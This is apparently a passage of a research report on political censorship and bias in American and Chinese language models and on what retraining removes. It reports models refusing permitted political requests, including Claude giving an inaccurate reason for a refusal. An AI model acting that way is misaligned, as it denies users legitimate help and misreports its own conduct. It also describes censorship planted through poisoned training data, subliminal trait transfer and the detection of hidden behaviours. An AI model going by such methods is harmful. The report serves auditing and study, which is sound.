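| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7 | 35 |
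| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |

The open-weight models, Llama and DeepSeek, behaved almost alike. Only about a fifth of the requests about restrictive places concerned China. Refusing all of those would account for only 20 of DeepSeek R1's 30 points, so it must have refused requests about other governments too. DeepSeek V3 declined to write a flyer against the Saudi government, partly on the ground that it could violate Saudi law. Llama refused all five flyers about each of Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the king of Cambodia, but wrote every one about Donald Trump, King Charles and Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

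A Cambodian who wants to criticise the king may thus get no more help from Llama than from DeepSeek. The Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy" because the requests came from Australia, where the Cambodian law does not apply. Board member Nicolas Suzor argues in *An Export We Don't Want* that models are passing on repressive governments' speech limits to all their users.

The pattern is real, but its cause is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Taiwan protects free speech, so its law can't be the reason. A general habit of avoiding sensitive subjects would explain the results for both Taiwan and Thailand. So would training that discourages a model from putting protesters in danger, a risk mentioned in several refusals. The models' own explanations don't settle the question, because Claude sometimes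 replied that it could not make protest flyers about any political leader, even though it had made all five about Trump.

When the models did give opinions, they did not favour repressive governments. They were more likely to tell a user to support a government if it permitted criticism, and more likely to advise against protesting where criticism is illegal, usually because of the danger and rarely in support of the rulers. This advice is cautious rather than propagandistic, though a dissident might find it patronising.

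American companies have since replaced the closed models in the study, so the results for Llama and DeepSeek now matter most to adopters.

### Answers that comply and take a side

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) studied ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to the user's boss, the plot of a novel or an outline for a report. It combined 100 such requests with 60 political issues, half about China and half about the United States, in three wordings and two languages, giving 36,000 prompts for each of four models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each text the models wrote was favourable, neutral or critical.

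Refusals never exceeded 5.3%, so nearly all the differences were in framing. Each number in the table is the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of critical ones, so a positive number means the model wrote favourably more often than critically.

| Model | On China, in English | On China, in Chinese | On the US, in English | On the US, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
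| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −18.0 | 23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 | −14.3 | 28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

Each pair of models was more favorable to its own country than the other pair was. In English, the American and Chinese pairs differed by about 9 points on China and 13 points on the United States. These results give no basis for treating the American models as the neutral ones, so any concern about the difference on China also applies to the difference on the United States.

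In English, all four models, including the two Chinese ones, were critical of China more often than favourable. The choice of issues probably contributed, because Lim and Röttger took the issues about China from American news, including cyber-espionage and the treatment of the Uyghurs. Comparisons between the models are therefore more informative than how critical each one was.

Overall, language made a larger difference than a model's origin, mainly because of the issues about China. All four models wrote more favourably about China in Chinese. In Lim and Röttger's totals, the two Chinese models also became more critical of the United States in Chinese, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama became more favourable towards it. Lim and Röttger nevertheless describe the more critical shift as applying to models generally.

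Few adopters in Africa or Latin America work in Chinese, so tests in other languages matter more to them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured how far models agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In late 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The low scores are reassuring for Spanish and Arabic speakers, but they don't guarantee the same result in Swahili or Hindi.

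CAISI is also a party to the contest. Under the Action Plan, it must evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented its first report, on DeepSeek, as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". In that report, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Because the test used Beijing's talking points, it can't show whether American models repeat Washington's. CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) cover capabilities, costs and security, and give no results on political content.

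Chinese framing also appears in answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), examined answers to questions about other countries' politics, human rights and foreign affairs. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four. The country's friendliness to China, type of government and location made no difference. Across the ten topics most affected, the share of answers with significant party framing was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin. For adopting countries, this is more worrying than any answer about Tiananmen, because people there are far more likely to ask about their own governments.

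The most recent comparison, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), complicates all of this. For Vals AI, a company that tests models, Ozerov asked 25 models hundreds of sensitive questions in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese. By the study's openly Western standard, an answer leaned towards China if it agreed with official positions, sided with government authority, or described the Chinese government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive.

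Chinese models fill the top six places in Ozerov's ranking, with DeepSeek R1 first. Lower down, Chinese models are mixed with models from other countries. MiMo V2.6 Pro, from China, leaned towards Beijing less than Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, also Chinese, answered with a plain yes and a list.

Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model still refuses often, but most other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse the official position instead. Rules that penalise silence as well as forbidden speech would explain this, although he did not test this explanation. Some subjects still seem to be blocked. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, published the same month, reports that Qwen contains no information about Tiananmen Square.

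A shift from refusing to endorsing is not obviously an improvement for users. When a model refuses, they at least know that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but they may not realize this when it fluently repeats Beijing's account of Xinjiang.

A model's answers also depend on how it is used. Most models leaned further towards China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the Chinese models changed most. Ozerov also found a small gap between the two Chinese scripts, like the one Ko found on Taiwan. Chinese models generally leaned less towards China when he told them they were working for a US company, or when he ran them inside software for coding agents. Forcing a yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially, and made the models more likely to reason about what answer the tester expected. A single score for "Qwen" or "Kimi" therefore describes only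 one way of using the model. Derivative models vary further. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that some drop the original's censorship, while China Media Project found that developers struggled to remove it.

### Whether the restrictions are equivalent

Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on human rights in China, rejects the conclusion that the United States and China both export censorship, even if Llama protects the king of Cambodia and DeepSeek protects Xi Jinping. She argues that the Chinese state imposes its restrictions deliberately and that the people who live under them have no way to challenge them.

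The evidence supports her on intent. Article 4 states what the government wants, and the regulator checks that companies comply. Nobody has found an American rule that requires Meta to shield the Cambodian king from criticism. American models also differ from one another, as one would expect if each company made its own choices. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than half of those about restrictive places.

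Her argument about appeal is also good. The Oversight Board could publish a study that criticised Meta and its competitors by name, and journalists could report it. A Chinese body probably could not publish a similar study of DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen.

A common argument is that users abroad can't contest the rules built into either American or Chinese models. A Cambodian can't vote in American elections, and has no more influence over how Meta trains its models than over how Alibaba does. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about posts on Meta's platforms, but it can only recommend that AI companies disclose government requests and tell users when a law or policy has affected an answer. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta declined to comment on the findings, and that Anthropic, OpenAI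 and Google did not respond.

Foreign users have no formal say, as this reply points out, but they benefit from other people's complaints more than it acknowledges. If journalists in New York embarrass a company into fixing its next release, users in Phnom Penh get the fix too. Such fixes aren't guaranteed, and they don't change weights that people have already downloaded. Still, a Cambodian user of a Chinese model can expect even less from public criticism in China.

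Part of the disagreement is about whom the comparison is for. A government choosing a supplier for the next ten years has good reason to care about intent, because a state that has ordered one set of restrictions can order others. Someone who wants a flyer this afternoon cares only whether the model will write it, which depends on the flyer's target. The Chinese models are much more restrictive about China, but the Board's results give little reason to prefer Llama to DeepSeek for a flyer about Thailand, Cambodia or Saudi Arabia.

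Intent may also become a weaker basis for the distinction. The American government now tells companies what kind of bias to avoid if they want government contracts. If a future administration used that power to favour its own positions, American restrictions would be deliberate too, although companies could still refuse the contracts or go to court.

### Crop advice and customer service

Nearly all these tests use political questions, but most products are used for other things. The tests provide no evidence that a model's position on Xinjiang changes what it tells a farmer about maize blight. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese models were 8 percentage points more likely to refuse help with organising a harmless community activity than with a similar task for one person. There were only twelve such requests, so the difference is about two refusals.

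Politics can still affect routine work. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A travel agency in Nairobi would be unlikely to know the reason for such a refusal. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, insert official Chinese terminology into ordinary tasks in a way that implies Taiwan is part of China. An online shop could end up with such wording on its delivery pages without anyone asking a political question.

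People also use AI products for tasks beyond their stated purpose. A farmers' cooperative might use its AI crop adviser to draft a call for a boycott over fertiliser prices. Chinese models refused similar requests about a quarter of the time when the setting was foreign, and more often when the requests involved organising people. A school tutor, a news summariser or a ministry's help desk would get political questions every day.

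How much an adopter should worry therefore depends mostly on the product. A company that uses a model to answer questions about phone bills can test a few hundred typical conversations, check the names the model uses for countries and territories, and probably stop there. A broadcaster or an education ministry needs to test the model on its own country's disputes, in the languages its audience uses, and read the answers as well as count the refusals.

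Ozerov found that JEV and other models that choose between fixed options gave high probabilities to some pro-China positions. If a ministry used one to sort citizens' comments by urgency or accuracy, its staff would see only the sorted list, so a slant would be much harder to notice than in a chatbot's written answers.

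## What retraining changes and what it leaves

An adopter that holds the weights can try to remove a slant by retraining the model, but it has to decide what to change. It might want the model to stop refusing certain requests, take a different position on a dispute, or reflect what the adopter's population thinks about religion and family. These aims need different training examples, and achieving one can leave the others unmet. For instance, Ko's edited Qwen stopped refusing questions about 1989 but still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the PRC.

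Refusals are the easiest behavior to remove. They tend to share one pattern of internal activity, which volunteers can find and remove without teaching the model anything new. Positions on particular disputes don't seem to share a pattern that can be edited this way. Ko looked for one by extracting a pattern from statements that used Taiwan's official name and adding it to the models' internal activity, but scores on new statements rose by only 0.04 to 0.06 on his scale from −1 to 1.

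### Training for another purpose

Most adopters retrain a model for reasons other than changing its values, such as teaching it Luganda or the treatment of maize blight. Fine-tuning penalizes the model's errors in much the same way as pretraining, but only on the adopter's own examples. If none of them mentions Taiwan or divorce, the training gives the model no direct incentive to change its answers on either subject. Those answers may still shift, because the same weights handle every subject, but the adopter has no control over how they shift.

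The usual method also changes few numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to make the small add-on files that many adopters train. It leaves each original table of weights, W, as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

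Fine-tuning can change a model's opinions. Bhatia and colleagues shifted models' stances on immigration by 15 points or more by fine-tuning them on ordinary example conversations. *Inherited Weights* (2026) argues that fine-tuning mostly teaches format, and that a model's cultural defaults and opinions come from its pretraining text. This is too strong as a general rule, but it is more convincing when the fine-tuning examples are unrelated to those defaults and opinions.

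Training in a new language is a harder case, because the new text also introduces opinions. But the language may matter less than the opinions. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on English text with Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese text with Western norms. An adopter that translates American example conversations into Swahili is taking an approach close to the less successful one. This may be one reason models adapted to Southeast Asia matched Indonesians' choices little better than the models they came from.

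### Japanese models built on Qwen

The closest test of what survives retraining comes from Japan, where six companies had released at least 19 models built on Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) put 300 questions in Chinese to 25 open-weight models, including four Japanese derivatives of Qwen. The questions covered subversion, national security and separatism, and came from a practice set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University wrote to help developers meet the government's requirements. Ito and Takaguchi counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "sorry" or "cannot answer", and as a reservation if it contained phrases such as "As an AI language model".

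| Models | Average with refusal or reservation (%) | Individual models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (17) | 40.7 | 0 to 67.0 |
| Qwen models among them (9) | 54.2 | 29.7 to 67.0 |
| Japanese derivatives (4) | 11.7 | 0, 0, 11.0, 35.7 |
| Western, all Llama (4) | 5.8 | 0, 0.3, 1.3, 21.3 |

Refusal rates varied widely among the derivatives, although the averages suggest that retraining removed most of the censorship and left a little everywhere. Two derivatives never refused, and one refused nearly as often as the average Chinese model. Retraining may have removed much of that derivative's censorship or none of it, because the Qwen models' own refusal rates ranged from 29.7% to 67%. Ito and Takaguchi withheld the derivatives' names, so readers can't compare each one with its original.

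All four derivatives had further pretraining on Japanese text, so that alone can't explain why they differ. The companies may have started from different versions of Qwen. Developers often release both a pretrained version and a chat version that has also had post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the pretrained version of Qwen 2.5 to reproduce the chat version's internal activity on harmless prompts. The match carried over to other subjects but broke down on sensitive questions about China. The same procedure with Llama 2 produced no such breakdown, which suggests the cause is specific to Qwen's post-training. A company that starts from the pretrained version and does its own post-training might therefore avoid much of the censorship, though it would still get whatever the pretraining text contributed. It is unknown whether any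 of the Japanese companies did this.

Counting phrases also misses answers that comply but take a side. Asked about Taiwan, one derivative replied that the island is "an inseparable part of China", which contains none of the listed phrases. Such answers are common in Chinese. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that human reviewers found propaganda framing in 94% of Qwen's answers to 32 sensitive questions in Chinese. A derivative that never refuses could therefore still favour Beijing, although Ito and Takaguchi's own reading of the answers suggested that two of the four derivatives had lost much of their political character.

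The count can also be too high, because a model might refuse a question for reasons that have nothing to do with China. One question, for example, asks how to use false information to stir up support for Uyghur independence. Most of the Western average comes from one cautious model, Llama 2 13B.

The larger gap for Japanese customers is that Ito and Takaguchi asked no questions in Japanese. Chinese models usually follow Beijing's line most closely in Chinese, so the derivatives may behave better in Japanese. Four models from three companies in a rich country are also weak evidence about Uganda or Indonesia. The study does give good reason to distrust labels, since projects run by Japan's economy ministry and a national research agency list some of the 19 derivatives as "domestic base models".

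### Learning from a censored teacher

An adopter can also avoid Chinese weights and use a Chinese model only to train another model. Results seem to conflict on whether this transfers censorship. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that censorship transferred easily from DeepSeek R1 to another model. CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customised models, found in July 2026 that none transferred from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

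Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three other models treated as harmless. R1 rarely refused outright. In 97% of cases it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. The researchers tried the same prompts on the six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, four of them built on Qwen and two on Llama. These models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts. R1's censorship therefore mostly did not carry over to the distilled models DeepSeek released, at least in English.

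Censorship transferred strongly once Naseh and colleagues put censored answers into the training data. They added some of R1's answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a small Qwen 2.5 model on the mixture. With ten added answers, the model censored its responses to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with thirty, 95.5%. It also censored more responses on other Chinese subjects. Its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little, so an adopter who ran only those tests would not have noticed the censorship.

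CTGT's training data contained no such answers. The company used DeepSeek to teach finance to OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to cgorlla in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. It then tested DeepSeek (the teacher) and the retrained gpt-oss models (the students) on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, which both involved mass famine under communist rule. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the main political pairs, the teacher's scores for the two subjects differed by 45 points on average, while every student stayed within one point of the original gpt-oss. Albergotti gives an example in which DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and the student wrote that evidence showed the state had held them in "internment-type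 facilities".

The difference in training data explains most of the conflict. A model learns how to answer questions about Taiwan from thirty answers about Taiwan, not from finance problems. Critics of CTGT's test called the result obvious for this reason. The company replied that it wanted to know whether censorship could pass through unrelated data. That is a fair question, because other traits can. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a teacher model with a preference for owls passed it to a student model through lists of numbers alone.

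That effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same model family. DeepSeek and gpt-oss come from different families, so cgorlla expected no transfer, and CTGT plans to repeat the test with a Chinese student such as Qwen. However, some transfer may still occur between unrelated families. In *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, the American model OLMo named OpenAI as its employer in 7 of 8 attempts after training on GPT-4o's answers. Training on DeepSeek-V3's answers had little such effect.

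CTGT tested one pairing of model families, and it has a commercial interest in reassuring the banks and other regulated companies it serves, although the models it sells do not use Chinese ones. Albergotti's headline, that censorship in Chinese models "can be undone", goes further than the test, because the student models were American and never had DeepSeek's censorship. A developer in Kampala who fine-tunes Qwen, however, starts with weights that already reflect Alibaba's post-training.

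### Perplexity's version of DeepSeek R1

Perplexity, an American search company, tried to remove the Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1 by retraining it. It released the result in early 2025 as R1 1776, a name that recalls the American Declaration of Independence. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the method. Experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and a classifier picked out 40,000 prompts on those topics. Perplexity then produced factual answers, with reasoning in R1's style, and fine-tuned the model on them. In the company's test of 1,000 prompts, the share of censored answers fell from about 85% to zero. Scores on general tests hardly changed, and the largest drop was about one point, in competition mathematics.

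Retraining can matter for ordinary business questions. In an example from eWeek, a user asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1's answer repeated China's claim to the island and included no forecast, while R1 1776's answer covered export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

The download page for Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the model's answers as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but the evidence supports a narrower claim. Naseh and colleagues found no censored answers from R1 1776 on any of their 10,030 prompts. They also got the original model to answer 600 of those prompts and compared the two models' accuracy. Two OpenAI models, acting as judges, preferred the original's answers 58% and 62.5% of the time. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. AI judges can also get such details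 wrong, and the researchers were promoting a rival method, so the result is only a warning that a model can become more forthcoming without becoming more accurate.

In the test for bias, the original R1's answers were closer than the retrained model's to those of OpenAI's o3-mini about 70% of the time. But this test uses one American company's model as the neutral standard for judging another's.

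The retraining may not have worked equally well in every language. R1 1776 refused many requests in Chinese, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in News Minimalist's *AI responses on China vary by language used*, even though Perplexity's own test was multilingual.

Perplexity retrained R1 on topics that China censors. Nothing in its description suggests that it looked for other slants, such as R1's refusals to help people criticise other governments, or considered what someone in Nairobi might find missing. An adopter who downloads R1 1776 replaces the judgement of a regulator in Beijing with that of a company in San Francisco. On the killings of 1989 this is a clear gain, because a factual answer is better than a refusal. On disputes about values, Perplexity's staff decided what a good answer was, and adopters had no say. Few adopters could redo the work themselves, because R1 has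 671 billion parameters, and Naseh and colleagues consider post-training on that scale beyond the means of academic researchers.

### Training towards a population

Adding local values requires evidence of what local people think. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked models to answer as people of a given country, age, sex and education, then tried to improve the answers. For each of two models, they picked the five groups it portrayed worst, which were all American for Bielik, the Polish model, and all Chinese for the small Qwen3-4B. They trained each model on its five groups' most common answers to about 200 survey questions, none about religion, and then asked again how important God was in these people's lives. The training data did not include the answer to that question, so any improvement would have to come from a broader pattern in the groups' views.

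Bielik improved with training. Before training, when it answered as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it chose 5 out of 10 on 90% of attempts, whereas 37% of the real men chose 10. Training reduced the distance between its answers and theirs from 0.365 to 0.289, where 0 is a perfect match. Qwen got worse on four of its five groups, although with so few groups this could be chance. In the group it portrayed worst, Chinese men over 65, its answers became more religious, even though its training examples came from one of the least religious populations in the survey.

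The next table gives the average percentage change in distance, so a negative number means that the answers moved closer to people's.

| Model | Five target groups | Other American groups | Slovak groups | Other Chinese groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, trained on Americans | −16.8 | +6.3 | −10.4 | +50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Chinese people | +13.9 | −13.5 | +1.6 | +27.6 |

Bielik had apparently learned to portray everyone as more religious. This improved its results for Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans, but worsened them for Chinese people. Before training, the five groups it did worst on were all American, and afterwards they were all older Chinese people. When Czolgowski and Iyasele pooled all the groups outside the training set, the gains and losses largely cancelled out, leaving no statistically significant change. A developer who looked only at the pooled result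 would have concluded that training had no side effects.

The same thing could happen within a country that has large religious or regional differences. Training a model towards the majority in southern Nigeria might make it worse for the north. One solution is to train a separate add-on for each group, as the earlier project OpinionGPT did for eleven groups, but then someone has to decide which add-on each user gets.

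The training examples contain only each group's most common answer, so they hide disagreement within the group, as Muthugala and colleagues' list of Sri Lankan values does. The test measured how well a model imitates a person described to it. Adopters usually care more about how a model answers when it has no information about the user, which the study did not measure. Because the study used one test question and three countries, it is better evidence that side effects occur than that the training works.

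### What a small team can afford and check

Computing costs are not the main obstacle to retraining small models. Retraining took 13.6 minutes for Bielik and 4.9 minutes for Qwen on a single data-centre graphics card. Asking three models 18,900 questions took about 49 minutes. A team that can afford to retrain a model of this size can also afford to test it before and after.

Data and readers are harder to find. The latest wave of the World Values Survey doesn't cover Poland, so Czolgowski and Iyasele used Slovaks as a substitute. That wave also leaves out many adopting countries, and teams there would have to run their own surveys, as Muthugala and colleagues did in Sri Lanka.

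The most useful check is to ask the original and retrained models the same questions, in every language that users speak, and compare which ones they refuse and what positions they take. The results also need to be broken down by region, religion or age, including for groups that the training did not target. Retraining can also weaken refusals of dangerous requests, so the test should include such requests.

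The questions should resemble the tasks the product will be used for. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when R1 summarised or translated articles that China had deleted from the web, although it censored its answers to direct questions on such subjects.

Training data written by another model is worth checking before use. In the Taiwan experiment, thirty censored answers among 1,030 examples were enough to change the student model. A random sample of 100 of those examples would have about a 95% chance of including at least one censored answer. If there were only ten among 1,010, the chance would fall to about 65%, so it is safer to search the whole set for the names of disputed places, leaders and events.

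CTGT has published its prompts and code. Its matched pairs are worth copying because they separate a model's reluctance about one country from its general caution, but its political pairs are about China. A Kenyan broadcaster would have to write its own, for instance on a disputed election in Kenya and a similar one abroad, and find people who know both elections well enough to judge the answers.

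## How well foreign models handle local languages

A model might misunderstand election questions that a Kenyan broadcaster wrote in Kikuyu. Language ability is part of the question of values because a developer's choice of training text decides whose speech a model understands and whose knowledge it can draw on, even if the developer has no opinion about the languages left out. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies building for the whole world favour languages with many speakers, plenty of data and good revenue prospects. In 2025 ChatGPT officially supported 59 languages, while Africa alone has more than 2,000.

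A model can be fluent in a language and still be unable to answer many questions about the place where people speak it. It may fail to give the title of the king of Buganda, in Uganda (Kabaka), or the number of harvests a district gets in a year. A model that gets such facts right may still misjudge local norms, such as which subjects make people angry. Most benchmarks measure fluency, usually through translation, because a program can score translations.

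### Paying by the token

Developers build a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, before pretraining. The most common method is to start with single bytes, find the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, join them into a new token, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words get their own tokens. "Hospital" probably needs one token, while the Luganda word for it, "eddwaliro", may need four or five.

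If a text needs more tokens in a local language than in English, it costs proportionally more for a user who pays by the token and takes up proportionally more of the context window (the most text a model can handle at once). Suppose it needs 2.5 times as many. An answer that costs $1 in English then costs $2.50, and a window with room for 100 pages of English holds 40. Even when run locally, the model takes about 2.5 times as long to write the answer, because it writes one token at a time.

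The ratio can be much worse for non-Latin scripts. Akera and colleagues report that SeaLLM, a family of models from Alibaba's research academy, compressed text in such scripts up to nine times better than models optimised for English. At a ratio of nine, the 100-page window would hold 11 pages. Adopters can add local tokens to the vocabulary, as AI Singapore did for its SEA-LION models, but must then train the model to use them.

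Benjamin Tseng claims on his blog that Chinese models have an advantage with local languages because their larger vocabularies split non-English words into fewer pieces. He gives no measurements, and Chinese models don't consistently have larger vocabularies. Google's Gemma 3 has about 262,000 tokens and Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000, while the Chinese models Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V3 have about 151,000 and 128,000. And a larger vocabulary helps Luganda speakers only if the extra tokens represent pieces of Luganda words.

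The price of each token probably matters more than the number of tokens. Kimi costs about $3.40 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 for GPT-5.5, according to *中国正在提供能使用非洲各种语言的人工智能(AI)* (彼得斯, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's translation of a Foreign Policy article. At those prices, Kimi would cost more than Claude only if it used over seven times as many tokens for the same answer.

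### How Sunbird AI built Sunflower

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit that has partnered with the government since 2023, built the Sunflower language model on a Chinese base model. The American foundation Hewlett and a Canadian research agency funded the work. Aminah Zawedde, a senior official at the ICT ministry, unveiled Sunflower on 11 October 2025, according to *Uganda Launches AI Language Model That Beats ChatGPT at Local Languages* (Amonimo, 2025).

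Ugandans speak more than 40 languages from three language families. Sunbird aimed to cover all of them instead of a few large languages from across Africa. Many of Uganda's languages have little text of their own, but a model can apply some of what it learns from one language to a related one nearby.

Much of the text was not on the web. The team scanned out-of-print books, school textbooks and dictionaries, and collected proverbs and folklore from community archives. A Kampala radio station, Simba FM, supplied more than 500 hours of talk shows, which the team transcribed with a speech model it had trained on ten Ugandan languages. The team also had Bible translations in 28 languages, some in wording that nobody uses today. For the languages with the least text, it added machine translations of English sentences. All this came to about a billion characters, or 0.75 billion after the team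 removed duplicates and clutter.

Sunbird then trained two sizes of Qwen 3, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. It first continued pretraining them on the Ugandan text. For the larger model, this took about 8 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, so collecting the text was a far bigger job than the computing. After that, Sunbird fine-tuned the models on example requests, mostly for translation, using a small LoRA add-on.

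The resulting model translated well but handled conversation poorly, inventing facts and sometimes repeating a word endlessly. Sunbird therefore trained it on pairs of good and bad answers, adjusting its weights to favour the good ones. In one pair, the good answer gave the king of Buganda's title as Kabaka and the bad one gave it as Mwami. In another, the bad answer was a cover letter in Rukonjo that kept repeating a single phrase.

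### Good translation, weaker knowledge

To test the models, Akera and colleagues had a language model write five English sentences for each of 20 settings, including a bank, a farm and a local council. Professional translators put these 100 sentences into 31 Ugandan languages, which were all the languages the team could find a translator for. Each model then translated both from English into these languages and from them into English.

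The main measure was chrF, which compares short strings of characters in the model's translation with those in the human one. P is the share of the model's strings that also appear in the human translation, and R is the share of the human translation's strings that the model reproduced. In its usual form, the score counts R more heavily:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

If P is 0.5 and R is 0.4, the score is 1 / 2.4, or about 0.42. A perfect match scores 1. Any two texts in the same alphabet share some letters, so even a useless translation scores well above 0.

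The team also used AfriMMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam on subjects such as science, history and mathematics. It covers three of Sunflower's languages: Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili. Guessing would get about 25% of the answers right.

| Model | Translation, 31 languages (chrF) | Exam, three languages (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 32B | 0.40 | 41.7 |
| Sunflower 14B | 0.38 | 35.6 |
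| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0.27 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.23 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.19 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 32.3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.16 | 23.8 |

Sunflower was the best translator in 24 of the 31 languages. In one example, a user asked in Acholi how to apply for a Ugandan passport. Sunflower explained where to go, while ChatGPT interpreted the word for "document" as kilometres and replied with a question about which town called Lobo the user meant.

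GPT-4o translated much worse than Sunflower but answered far more exam questions correctly, although its exam score comes from another study and may not be strictly comparable. GPT-4o also scored higher in languages with more available text, with 77.4% in Swahili, 64.2% in Kinyarwanda and 52.8% in Luganda. Google and OpenAI have since replaced both closed models in the table, and the newer models may well have narrowed Sunflower's lead in translation.

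Qwen 3's score rose from near chance to 41.7% after Sunbird's training. Much of this gain probably came from understanding the questions better, since a model of that size would already have learned a good deal of school science in English. An adopter who teaches a model a language therefore also gives that language's speakers access to what the model learned from foreign text.

The exam measures general knowledge in an African language, not knowledge of Africa. Sunbird had questions about Ugandan culture, but it used them for training, so they can't test Sunflower. The closest evidence comes from volunteers who tried to make the model fail. They found that its recall of facts was mixed and that it would answer questions about things that don't exist. It didn't understand slang, and when they wrote in Dopadhola, it sometimes replied in Acholi, a related language with more training text.

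### Salaries and Chinese competitors, in Luganda

China Media Project checked Sunflower's grasp of local controversies, which these tests don't measure. It asked the model questions in Luganda about China and Uganda, three times each. The answers on Taiwan's history were balanced, but Sunflower called China a democracy with Chinese characteristics and avoided criticism when asked about China's human rights reputation. Ugandans often complain that local firms can't compete with Chinese ones. In two of its three answers on this subject, Sunflower mentioned only benefits, such as jobs and experience. In the third, it acknowledged that competition had hurt some businesses.

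Qwen 3 could barely handle Luganda before Sunbird retrained it. The retraining gave Luganda speakers a useful translator, but it also brought Qwen's portrayal of China into their language. Translation scores would not reveal this awkward side effect.

Sunflower's answer about parliamentary salaries in Uganda is harder to blame on Alibaba. Members of parliament set their own salaries, which are among the highest in the world, and many Ugandans are furious about it. Alibaba's Qwen readily described the controversy, but Sunflower replied that the salaries reflect how hard the members work and the need to attract talent.

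China Media Project worries that governments could use local models to control what people read in languages that large companies neglect. Sunbird's partnership with the government makes the concern reasonable, but there is no evidence that anyone asked for such an answer. The training text may have included official speeches defending the salaries. If China Media Project questioned Qwen in English, the change of language could also explain the difference. Three answers to one question are too few to establish the cause, but they show that Sunflower can write fluent Luganda about parliamentary pay while omitting what most Ugandans would mention.

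### Why Sunbird also used Gemma

Accounts differ on why Sunbird later worked with Google's Gemma. Munga gives practical reasons, mainly size and speech, and adds that Gemma's small models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3. According to a Radio France Internationale report, republished by allAfrica as *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), Sunbird turned to Google for another project because Sunflower had given pro-Beijing answers and avoided sensitive questions.

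Sunbird's own documents support the practical account. *Sunflower-Speech*'s description says that to make the Qwen version of Sunflower understand speech, the team had to join a separate speech model, a converter and the 32-billion-parameter language model. A phone can't run this combined system. The smallest Gemma 4 models already include an audio component, according to Google's developer guide, *Gemma 4 12B*.

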